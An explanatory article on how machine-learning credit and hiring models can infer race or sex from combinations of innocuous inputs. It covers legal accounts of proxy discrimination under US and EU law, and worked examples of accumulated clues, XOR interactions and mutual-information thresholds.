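# How deep networks can encode protected attributes in combinations of inputs, and how to test learned relationships against prior expectations

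## Models, inputs and protected attributes

Banks, insurers and employers use machine-learning models, which are formulas that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new people. Law and ethics restrict what their decisions may depend on. A personal characteristic restricted in this way, such as race, sex or age, is called a protected attribute (or "sensitive attribute"). The usual precaution is to leave it out of the data, but this can fail. A model that never receives an applicant's race may still compute something close to it from the address, job history, purchases and a few hundred other items that each look harmless, and its output may then depend on the result. Deep neural networks make the problem harder because nobody specifies how they combine inputs, and nobody can work it out by reading the finished formula.

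Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants for a personal loan will repay. It has several hundred facts about each applicant, including income, debts, open credit accounts, late payments, months in the current job, address and the hour the application arrived. It also has records of past borrowers, including who repaid, but it does not have anyone's race. This position is common in the United States, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules for consumer credit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. However, mortgage lenders must collect some of this information so that regulators can monitor them, and any lender may ask for it to test its own compliance.

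### From inputs to a prediction

An input is one of those facts, written as a number. The simplest model the lender could use is linear: it multiplies each input by a fixed number, the input's weight, and adds up the products. With income in tens of thousands of dollars as x₁ and the number of open credit accounts as x₂, a linear model might be

score = 0.5x₁ − 0.4x₂

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of repayment, so that a score of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%. The effect of credit accounts can be read directly from their weight of −0.4, which means that one more account lowers the score by 0.4 for every applicant. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) treat the size of a linear model's coefficient as a direct sign of how far its predictions depend on that input. A model with readable weights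 can still be harmful, because fifty small weights on inputs that each track race loosely can add up to a substantial difference in scores between racial groups.

A neural network puts intermediate steps between the inputs and the score. Here is one small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 6)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

The two middle quantities are hidden units, and they form a hidden layer. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the inputs and outputs zero if that sum is negative. The pair (h₁, h₂) is the network's representation of the applicant, meaning the numbers it computes from the inputs and then uses to compute the score. A deep network has several hidden layers, sometimes many, and each takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

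| Applicant | Representation (h₁, h₂) | Score | Score with one more account | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000, 2 accounts | (2, 0) | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| $20,000, 3 accounts | (0, 1) | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| $30,000, 1 account | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30,000, 5 accounts | (2, 2) | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The number of accounts affects the score through four weights, two leading into the hidden units (1 and 1) and two leading from those units to the score (1 and −2). No single weight gives the effect of an extra account, because that effect depends on which hidden units are above zero, and therefore on the applicant's income. An extra account raises the score of the applicant on $60,000 and lowers the score of the applicant on $20,000. To find out how the network treats an input, an analyst has to change the input and observe the output, as in the table. Weerts and colleagues point to interventions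 of this sort for complex models, although nobody can try every combination of several hundred inputs.

A training program sets the weights, rather than a person. It starts from arbitrary weights, predicts the outcome of each past loan, compares the prediction with what happened, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the applicant with $20,000 and three accounts repaid her loan, but the network had predicted only a 12% chance that she would. With a common measure of error and a step size of 0.1, the correction moves the weight on h₂ from −2 to about −1.91, and that change alone raises her predicted chance to 13%. The program repeats such corrections many times, over all the weights and all the past borrowers.

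This procedure minimizes only prediction error. Nobody decides what a hidden unit should represent, so a unit can come to track any combination of inputs that improves the predictions. The unit h₂, for example, measures how far an applicant's number of accounts exceeds her income in tens of thousands, a quantity that has no everyday name and that a loan officer would be unlikely to ask for. Some combinations that help predict repayment may also track race.

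### What the law restricts

US civil rights statutes list the attributes they protect, as Swisher describes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes deal with housing and disability, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 governs credit. The law sometimes permits direct use of a protected attribute. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age, provided that applicants aged 62 and over fare at least as well as younger ones.

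Disparate treatment is the US term for treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, as when a lender charges Black applicants a higher interest rate. Under US law, it requires either intent or an explicit classification by the attribute. Direct discrimination, the rough EU counterpart, requires no intent, and Weerts and colleagues note that a defendant can almost never justify it.

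Disparate impact covers neutral rules that burden one group more than others. For example, a mortgage lender that refused all small loans might turn away a larger share of Black applicants than of white ones without ever considering race. The lender can defend its rule if it can justify it well enough, both under disparate impact and under the European counterpart, indirect discrimination.

US credit law has recently narrowed the grounds for disparate-impact claims. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), an article on loan pricing, could still treat disparate impact as a basis for claims under both the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The change took effect on July 21, the date on the Federal Reserve's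 *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. Claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and state law, as the law-firm blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) pointed out. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to stop the rollback, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

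Under the new commentary, neutral criteria break the CFPB's rules only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on a protected basis. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that stands in for a protected attribute, though scholars disagree about exactly what qualifies. The prohibition therefore seems not to cover a proxy that a model formed during training if no one at the lender intended it.

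### The policy of leaving the attribute out

Computer scientists call removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) formally defines it as a condition met by any function from a set of inputs X to a prediction, as long as X does not include the protected attribute. The definition does not restrict how the function uses the remaining inputs.

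There were good reasons to exclude protected attributes from a model's inputs. If disparate treatment means acting on the attribute, a model without the attribute seems incapable of it. Weerts and colleagues report that most scholars of US law considered exclusion both necessary and sufficient, unless someone had deliberately chosen other variables to disadvantage a group. Exclusion is also easy to carry out, and an examiner can verify it by reading a list of column names. The imaginary lender has hardly any choice, since a lender may not base a credit decision on information it may not ask for. When a credit score came from a linear formula with a dozen inputs, a reviewer could also check each input and remove the obvious substitutes for race. This is impractical for a deep network with several hundred inputs.

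In most states, a lender may not ask whether an applicant for an individual unsecured loan is married. But it may ask about alimony, the source of the applicant's income, and whether anyone else is liable for the applicant's debts, and the CFPB accepts that the answers can indirectly disclose marital status. A single answer seldom reveals race in this way, but a combination of many answers may.

### From redlining to redundant encodings

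Lenders could discriminate by race without recording it long before machine learning. In redlining, they denied or limited loans in particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were people of color or poor. A lender needed only an address to do this, but the people who drew the neighbourhood boundaries knew why they had drawn them there.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) described a form of the problem that does not require such a person. In its motivating example, from consumer credit, a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments by browsing, location and shopping, and Capital One used a visitor's segment to decide which credit card to show. One segment, "White Picket Fences", held people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The paper's catalogue of unfair practices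 includes discrimination through "redundant encoding", where the decision-maker replaces an explicit test for the protected attribute with one that is equivalent in practice. The encoding is redundant because the data contain the attribute twice, so deleting the labelled copy leaves another.

Dwork and colleagues counted redlining as a well-known example. They added that, at the scale of months or years of someone's online activity, membership of a group may be "embedded holographically in the history", which leaves no single item to delete. They also warned that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect without anyone knowing that they exist. Their evidence was slight, consisting of an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook. They proposed defining an explicit measure of how similar any two people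 are for the task at hand and requiring that similar people receive similar treatment, rather than blinding the system to protected attributes.

Within a few years the point needed little argument. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which Hardt also worked on, dismissed unawareness in a sentence as "ineffective" because of redundant encodings, and credited the observation to a 2008 paper by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini. Barocas and Selbst presented the problem to a legal audience in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). They argued that data mining can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers or reflect biases that persist in society, without anyone intending the result. They also made this point about intent to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In a 2020 law review article, Prince and Schwarcz argued that a firm may discriminate by proxy unwittingly,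 knowing only that a neutral practice "produces desirable outcomes".

Cleaning the data more thoroughly does not easily solve the problem because, as Barocas (2019) observed in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, accurate decisions often require inputs that are somehow correlated with a protected attribute. There is no obvious way to tell how strongly an input, or a set of inputs, must be correlated before it is worrying, or when an input's relevance justifies using it despite the correlation. Income is the clearest example for the lender, since it is relevant to repayment but average incomes in the United States also differ by race.

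The evidence on how much real datasets reveal about protected attributes is more mixed than the literature's confidence suggests. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) objects that the textbook argument assumes independent inputs, while real inputs overlap. In the health records of more than five million US patients, over 1,000 medical and administrative features added little information about race beyond what names and addresses already gave. Because this result concerns only what the features added, a model without names and addresses might still get a fair amount of information about race from the rest. Cheng and colleagues also cite an analysis of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did. If that holds for the imaginary lender, removing the address would be poor protection.

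The lender needs to know whether some combination of its several hundred inputs can encode race, even when a reviewer who checks each input separately finds nothing wrong. Swisher describes the same obstacle in court, where a plaintiff may be unable to blame any single input because the disparity comes from many inputs together. The lender's analysts also check a model against their prior expectations, which are beliefs formed before they look at it about how each input should affect the output. For instance, more late payments should lower the predicted chance of repayment. The analysts trust the model more when the relationships it has learned match these expectations, but they also need to know whether that match is any reason to believe the model is not inferring race.

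## What makes a combination of inputs a proxy

Before the lender's analysts can look for proxies for race, they must decide what counts as one. "ZIP code is a proxy for race" usually means that the two are associated, while "the model uses ZIP code as a proxy for race" describes what the model does. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) calls the first idea proxy capacity, which is how accurately one could recreate the protected attribute from an input or combination of inputs, and the second proxy use, which is how much those inputs help determine the model's output. Both are matters of degree, and Weerts and colleagues later built a legal test on these two concepts.

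### Capacity and use

A photograph of a face has a lot of capacity, since modern algorithms could probably predict skin colour from it. As Weerts and colleagues point out, this does not show that every face recognition system uses that capacity to disadvantage a racial group. The lender's model might likewise receive ZIP codes without using them, for example when the training procedure penalises complexity and other inputs are more informative.

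Models more commonly use an input that has no capacity to predict the protected attribute. If applicants of every race apply at the same hours, the hour of an application cannot be a proxy for race, even if the score depends heavily on it.

An input may not seem like a proxy even when it is associated with a protected attribute and the model depends on it. Suppose a medical model predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the allele that causes it. The test result is associated with race, and the model uses it. Tschantz nevertheless finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, because the test and the disease are more closely related to each other than either is to race.

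Capacity also depends on the population in which it is measured. In an example from Tschantz, an input has no correlation with the protected attribute in the world as a whole, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A firm sells its hiring model worldwide, but most of the users are in Atlanta. No population is obviously the right one for measuring capacity here, and an auditor who tries enough populations will find some capacity in almost any input. Tschantz calls this "proxy fishing". For the lender, its own applicants seem the most relevant population, although they may differ from the country as a whole.

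### Simple and complex proxies

A simple proxy is a single input linked to the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues looked for simple proxies in the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. All but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives were women. Yet the mutual information between this column and sex, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was low because other entries, such as "own child", covered many people of both sexes. Mutual information is an average over everyone, so it can be modest even when an input reveals the attribute almost perfectly for nearly half the people.

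A complex proxy is a set of inputs linked to a protected attribute only or mainly in combination. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Decades later, neither the school's name nor a graduation year alone reveals much about a graduate's sex, but together they can identify a graduate as male with certainty. An analyst who knew the school's history could create a new column, "attended while single-sex", and check it like any simple proxy. An analyst can't do this for a combination that a network has found but nobody has thought of.

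It can be unclear which input to call the proxy. The language someone speaks at home is a much better sign of being an immigrant if one also knows the country. Tschantz notes that one could call language the proxy, call it a proxy only given the country, or call the two a joint proxy. The joint description seems most natural for a network that receives both inputs, but it means that removing either one may be enough to stop the other from working as a proxy.

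Whether a model can exploit a proxy also depends on its type. If a protected attribute equals the product of two inputs, the pair has perfect capacity, but a linear model would struggle to exploit it because it cannot multiply its inputs. A more flexible model could exploit the pair. Weerts and colleagues therefore recommend measuring capacity with a model of the same type as the one in use.

### Two cases and four accounts

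The sickle cell example suggests that a proxy needs something besides capacity and use, and scholars disagree about what it is. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) tests their answers on two cases. In the first, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, and the insurer's model instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the second, called "unintentional redlining", a bank trains a model without data on race. The model uses ZIP codes to predict repayment, and the bank disproportionately turns away Black and Latino borrowers.

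Her cases separate four accounts of what a proxy is:

| Account | What makes an input a proxy | Facebook group | Unintentional redlining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | It predicts the outcome through its link to the attribute | Yes | Probably not |
| Causal | The attribute is among its causes | Usually | Yes |
| Historical | Past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Probably not | Yes |
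| Intentional | Someone chose it in order to reach the group | No | No |

A statistical definition of a proxy must require more than correlation, since most inputs have some correlation with race. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, require that an input's usefulness to the firm derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact on the protected group. Their example is a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. If a life insurer already knew each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably not improve its predictions of future claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if the insurer's prices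 harm Black applicants most, because membership would predict claims just as well among applicants of the same race.

The lender could apply this test to ZIP codes if it had data on race. Suppose that 80% of borrowers in a northern ZIP code are Black and 20% are white, that the proportions are reversed in a southern one, and that 82% of northern and 88% of southern borrowers repay. At least two sets of repayment rates fit these figures:

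| | North, Black | North, white | South, Black | South, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code predicts only through race | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| ZIP code predicts equally well within each race | 82% | 82% | 88% | 88% |

ZIP code counts as a proxy with the rates in the top row, where it is useful only because it reveals something about race, but not with those in the bottom row. A lender without data on race sees 82% and 88% in both cases, so it cannot run the test on its own records.

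Hellman objects that real ZIP codes are closer to the bottom row. They track wealth and income as well as race, and would still predict repayment to a significant degree after controlling for race. Unintentional redlining would then not count as proxy discrimination under the account, though many people regard it as a clear case. However, she takes the account to require that an input predict only through the attribute, whereas Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part". Under their wording, a ZIP code whose predictive power came partly from race could qualify as a proxy if the lender's other data did not capture the same information more directly. Whether it qualified might then depend on how much the lender knew about its applicants' wealth.

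Comparing model weights can also fail to show which of two inputs is a proxy for the other. Some researchers fit a model with and without the protected attribute, and treat an input as a proxy if its weight shrinks when the attribute is included. Tschantz considers two inputs that carry identical information. Ridge regression, a method that tends to spread weight across related inputs, gives either one a weight of 1 when it is alone and gives each 0.5 when both are present. An auditor could conclude that either input is a proxy for the other, depending on which one they started with, and only knowledge from outside the data can settle which conclusion is right.

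In 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues defined proxies using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. As Tschantz reports their definition, a proxy is a descendant of the protected attribute, meaning something downstream of it in the graph, "that we choose to label as a proxy". A model discriminates by proxy if changing the proxy would change the model's prediction, whether directly or through the proxy's effects on other inputs.

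The account works best when a model uses something indirectly. Weerts and colleagues describe a model for hiring programmers that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject and a large weight to years of programming experience. Computing students start programming earlier, so an applicant who had studied a different subject would have had different experience and a different score. Looking only at the weight on degree subject would miss this effect.

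Both of Hellman's cases mostly fit this account. A genetic disease leads people to join a support group, and race affects where people live. The account fits less well if a woman joined because her mother was ill. The mother's gene then explains both the daughter's membership and the daughter's genetic risk, while the daughter's own gene may have played no part in her joining. Tschantz gives a counterexample with the same structure. An employer that wants to avoid workers with expensive healthcare could ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low healthcare costs, and neither causes the other, but the question is still a reasonable proxy.

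The phrase "that we choose to label" raises a more serious difficulty. Hellman notes that race plausibly affects income through discrimination in employment and unequal education. Income and ZIP code may therefore both be descendants of race, and nothing in the graph justifies calling one a proxy and the other a legitimate measure of ability to repay. Weerts and colleagues report that some critics doubt race belongs in such a graph at all, partly because nobody can vary a person's race in an experiment and partly because a single point on a diagram represents a social category poorly. Defenders reply that auditors who draw the graph must at least state which causes they have in mind.

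*The Hard Proxy Problem*, by the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, gives a **historical** account of proxies. As Hellman reports it, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the protected group. Unintentional redlining is the strongest example for this view. If ZIP codes divide people by race because of past discrimination, a bank that uses them carries forward the effects of that discrimination, whatever the bank intends. Johnson does not require a present-day correlation between the feature and the attribute, and calls the focus on correlation "a red herring". If she is right, no statistical search of the lender's data can be guaranteed to find every proxy.

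The Facebook group is the counterexample because people with a genetic disease would probably seek out others in the same position even in a society that had never mistreated them. Hellman also questions Johnson's method. Johnson wants to describe what a proxy is, but she chooses between descriptions by asking which cases seem morally dubious, so her account may instead be about which inputs the law ought to treat with suspicion.

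**Intentional.** The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court would have treated the preference as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its harm to women, not merely in spite of that harm. By this test, traditional redlining involves a proxy, but neither of Hellman's cases does, and machine learning would hardly ever produce one unless a person had directed it to.

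### Why the accounts disagree

Hellman thinks the statistical, historical and intentional accounts each match a way people use the word "proxy", and she sees no way to choose between them as descriptions. She thinks people mainly want to know when a decision based on one trait should need as strong a justification as one based on the protected attribute itself. Calling something a proxy in this sense does not make its use wrong, because even direct use of a protected attribute is sometimes permissible.

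Whether a combination of inputs is a proxy depends partly on what discrimination is. In one example, an employer named Jack sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates a Black applicant as less qualified because of it. Jack discriminates if it is enough that race caused the treatment, but not if he must have treated race as his reason. A model has no reasons of its own, so if discrimination requires such a reason, a model can hardly ever discriminate by proxy without human instruction. If causation is enough, it can, and the statistical and historical accounts remain possible.

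The answer also depends on why the law protects race and sex but not, for example, the first letter of a surname. Hellman thinks treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to express contempt for them. She combines this with the causal view of discrimination and concludes that a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, uses a proxy for sex. A university that favours applicants whose parents did not graduate does not use a proxy for race, even if it adopted the policy to admit more Black and Latino students. Unintentional redlining is a closer case, but it plausibly involves a proxy because the history of redlining has given exclusion by ZIP code a racial meaning. She does not give her own view on the Facebook group.

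Her view is awkward to apply to deep networks because a weighted combination of forty inputs, unlike Wellesley or a ZIP code, has no meaning that the public recognises. It is hard to see what using the combination could express about race, even if it identified race almost perfectly. One could reply that a lender expresses something by keeping the model after learning what the combination measures. Anyone who would object even if the lender never found out probably needs a different theory of why race is protected, perhaps that people should not lose access to credit because of their race.

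### US credit law and intention

CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the April rule that dropped disparate impact, comes close to the intentional account. It still prohibits neutral criteria, but only when they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them to favour or disfavour people on that basis.

This wording is almost the same as that of a memorandum Attorney General Pam Bondi sent to federal agencies in July 2025, which Hellman quotes in discussing university admissions. The memorandum's examples of suspect criteria were "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting, so it seems to have been aimed at policies meant to help minorities rather than at models that infer race.

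The CFPB based its decision mainly on the text of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, also forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, a phrase the Supreme Court read as referring to effects. The agency also worried that liability for effects would lead lenders to consider protected attributes when designing their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. Some critics argued that intent is hard to prove and that disparate-impact claims are particularly important for automated credit models.

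The commentary to the rule is more optimistic about such models. It states that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment", and mentions a possible problem only where staff use discretion alongside the score. That description is reasonable for a short formula whose inputs someone has checked, but it is much less obviously true of a network that has learned to infer race.

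Suppose the lender's analysts discover that a combination inside their model closely tracks race, and the lender keeps it because it improves predictions. Under the reasoning in *Feeney*, the lender knows about the racial effect but does not intend it, because it keeps the combination in spite of that effect. A plaintiff could answer that if the combination predicts repayment only by revealing race, the lender is keeping it because it reveals race. Courts might also read a credit regulation differently, since *Feeney* concerned a legislature and the Constitution.

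Two lawsuits could change the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in the federal district court in Washington (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), so the rule has applied while the case continues, and the court's schedule for written arguments runs until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League's suit, which Rouzer announced in October, is before a federal court in Massachusetts.

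A central issue is whether the Act itself allows claims based on effects. The CFPB acknowledges that two federal appeals courts have held that it does and two more have assumed so, but considers their reasoning thin. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. If the plaintiffs win, a lender could again have to justify a proxy nobody intended.

### EU law and the inextricable link

EU law prohibits the use of some proxies even without intent to discriminate. Weerts and colleagues use the term inherent direct discrimination for decisions based on a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. The EU's Court of Justice has treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination. Where same-sex couples cannot marry, a credit model that used marriage to predict creditworthiness would discriminate directly by sexual orientation.

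The courts have not clearly defined such links. UK judges, whose case law developed alongside that of the EU, require an exact correspondence. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool admitted people free once they reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay, while women of the same age did not. The rule counted as direct discrimination because it disadvantaged only men, even though not all of them.

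The Court of Justice is somewhat more flexible. In 2021 it held that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous signs of religious, political or philosophical belief could be direct discrimination, even though some people might wear them for political reasons. But in 2017 it had refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

Weerts and colleagues infer from these cases that the relationship apparently has to be deterministic rather than just statistical, so that the criterion would not have applied to the person but for the protected attribute. The criterion must also have had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not have been the main cause. Predictive value is then no defence, since the Court of Justice has barred insurers from using sex to set premiums even though sex helps to predict claims.

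A combination of inputs can in principle be a proxy, as with a requirement to have attended a former boys' school before it admitted girls. But nobody knows how large or obscure a combination the courts would accept. A perfect match in the data is not enough on its own. All 23 people from Laos in the Adult dataset were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the sample is small, and Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept the link without a causal explanation.

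The US credit rule can therefore cover a fairly weak proxy if someone intended it, while the EU ban on direct discrimination can cover an unintended proxy if its link to the protected attribute is nearly perfect. A combination that a network formed by itself and that correctly identifies race for 85% of applicants would probably be covered by neither. An affected applicant would have to bring a claim based on the model's effects, where the law still allows one, and the lender could try to justify the model.

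### A threshold on the model's output

In 2026 Swisher proposed a test for plaintiffs who cannot identify the responsible inputs. It sets a threshold on the mutual information between a model's output and the protected attribute, a measure of how much the output reveals about the attribute.

One objection is that the test will flag any accurate model if outcomes differ between groups. Weerts and colleagues point out that if the outcome is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. Suppose an applicant pool contains two racial groups of equal size, and 90% of one and 70% of the other would repay. If a model predicted every repayment correctly, its predictions would provide 0.047 bits of information about an applicant's group, where 1 bit would identify the group with certainty. A test with a threshold of 0.01 bits would therefore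 flag this model.

A higher threshold would avoid that result and could still catch some bad models. For example, a model might infer each applicant's group and give everyone the group's average chance of repayment, 90% or 70%. Its output would reveal the full 1 bit of information about group membership. A threshold of 0.1 bits would flag this model and pass the perfect one, so the objection does not hold for every threshold.

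But a model can also discriminate on a small scale. Suppose another lender's model approves everyone except 2% of the second group, whom it identifies by a combination of inputs and rejects because of their race. Its decisions reveal only about 0.010 bits about race, much less than the perfect model's decisions do. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the perfect model. To tell the two apart, an auditor could measure how much the output reveals about race among people with the same repayment outcome, which is nothing for the perfect model. However, a lender does not normally find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

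## How inputs that reveal little alone can reveal a group together

A complex proxy can form through accumulation, where many weak clues add up, or through interaction, where the clue lies in how particular inputs combine. A linear model trained to predict race would find the accumulated clues but could miss an interaction completely.

### Adding up weak clues

Suppose the lender has 100 inputs. Within each of two racial groups, A and B, every input follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of every input is 0.2 higher in group B. The inputs are independent within each group, so once someone's group is known, one input gives no information about the others.

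The AUC of a single input is the chance that a random member of B has a higher value than a random member of A. The difference between two such people has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

AUC = Φ(0.2/√2) ≈ 0.56

This is barely better than guessing, and on a chart the two groups would overlap almost entirely.

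When all 100 inputs are added up, the group means of the sum differ by 100 × 0.2 = 20. The sum's variance within each group is 100, so its standard deviation is 10. The gap between the groups, d, is therefore 2 standard deviations, and the AUC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92. With k inputs, the difference in means is 0.2k and the standard deviation is √k, so d = 0.2√k and AUC = Φ(d/√2).

Real inputs are correlated, and even weak correlations change the result. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, each of the 100 × 99 ordered pairs adds 0.1 to the variance of the sum. This raises the variance from 100 to 1,090 and the standard deviation from 10 to about 33. The standardized gap between the groups shrinks to d = 20/33 ≈ 0.61, and the AUC falls to about 0.67.

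| Number of inputs | AUC of the sum, independent inputs | AUC of the sum, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.67 |

In the right-hand column, extra inputs soon add little. There, d = 0.2√(k/(1 + 0.1(k − 1))), which cannot exceed 0.2/√0.1 ≈ 0.63. The inputs share variation unrelated to race, and adding more inputs does not average it away. Weighting the inputs differently would not help, since they are all equally informative and equally correlated.

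This limits the claim in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) that, given enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected class from the whole set. The claim holds for independent clues, but when clues overlap, accuracy may level off well short of reliable prediction. Cheng and colleagues also gave overlap as their reason for doubting the textbook argument about redundant encodings.

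Datta and colleagues count something as a proxy for race only if it predicts race and race also predicts it. If it were enough for a set of inputs to predict race, nearly every machine-learning model would be using a proxy. A whole ZIP code fails this test because knowing someone's race does not tell you their ZIP code, but a quantity the model computes from the ZIP code, such as whether it is on a list of mostly white areas, can pass.

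Correlation between inputs can also make a group easier to identify. Suppose one input has the usual gap of 0.2, a second has no gap, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 within each group. The second input reveals nothing alone, but subtracting 0.9 times the second input from the first leaves the gap at 0.2 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19, which raises the AUC from 0.56 to 0.63. A linear model can do this subtraction, so the lender could not safely ignore an input just because it is unrelated to race by itself.

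### A clue that exists only in the pair

An artificial example shows a pure interaction between two yes-or-no inputs: whether an applicant applied by phone (x₁) and whether the applicant is paid weekly (x₂). Each is true of half of all applicants, independently of the other. Applicants belong to group B if exactly one is true and to group A otherwise. This rule is called "exclusive or", or XOR.

| x₁ | x₂ | Group | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
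|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Half the people who applied by phone are in group B, and so are half of those who did not. The same is true of weekly pay. The groups differ only in whether the two answers match, which they always do in group A and never do in group B.

The uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is one half. Before seeing any input, the lender has 1 bit of uncertainty about an applicant's group. Learning x₁ alone leaves the chances at 50–50, so the mutual information between x₁ and the group is 0 bits, and the same is true for x₂. Learning both inputs removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information between the pair and the group is 1 bit.

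If the two groups are the same size, each of the 100 independent inputs above carries about 0.007 bits of information about group membership. These amounts add up to 0.72 bits, but the inputs together provide only about 0.49 because some of their information overlaps. Inputs that are independent within each group can never reveal more together than the sum of what they reveal separately.

No linear model can compute XOR. To do so, the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would have to be positive for group B and zero or negative for group A. The two rows for group B require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two rows for group A require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, contradicting the first sum. A linear score with a well-placed cut-off still classifies three of the four rows correctly, but its AUC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, so an auditor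 who looked only at AUC would not detect any information about the group.

Two hidden units are enough for a neural network, as the right-hand columns of the table show. ReLU(z) means max(0, z), the operation in the small network described earlier. The first unit counts the yes answers. The second switches on only when both answers are yes, which lets the network cancel the count in that case.

### An exact definition of interaction

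Most combinations lie between simple addition and XOR. The functional ANOVA decomposition (short for analysis of variance) separates the two parts. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces it to work by Hoeffding in 1948 and Sobol' in 1969. It writes a function of two inputs as

F(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

F could be a model's score or, as here, the probability that someone with these inputs belongs to group B. When the inputs are independent, f₀ is the average of F over everyone. The main effect f₁(x₁) is the average of F among people with that value of x₁, minus f₀, and f₂(x₂) is defined the same way. The joint effect f₁₂ is what remains of F after subtracting f₀, f₁ and f₂. With more inputs, the joint effect of each triple is what remains after also subtracting the effects of its pairs, and larger sets follow the same pattern. Inputs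 interact if their joint effect is not zero.

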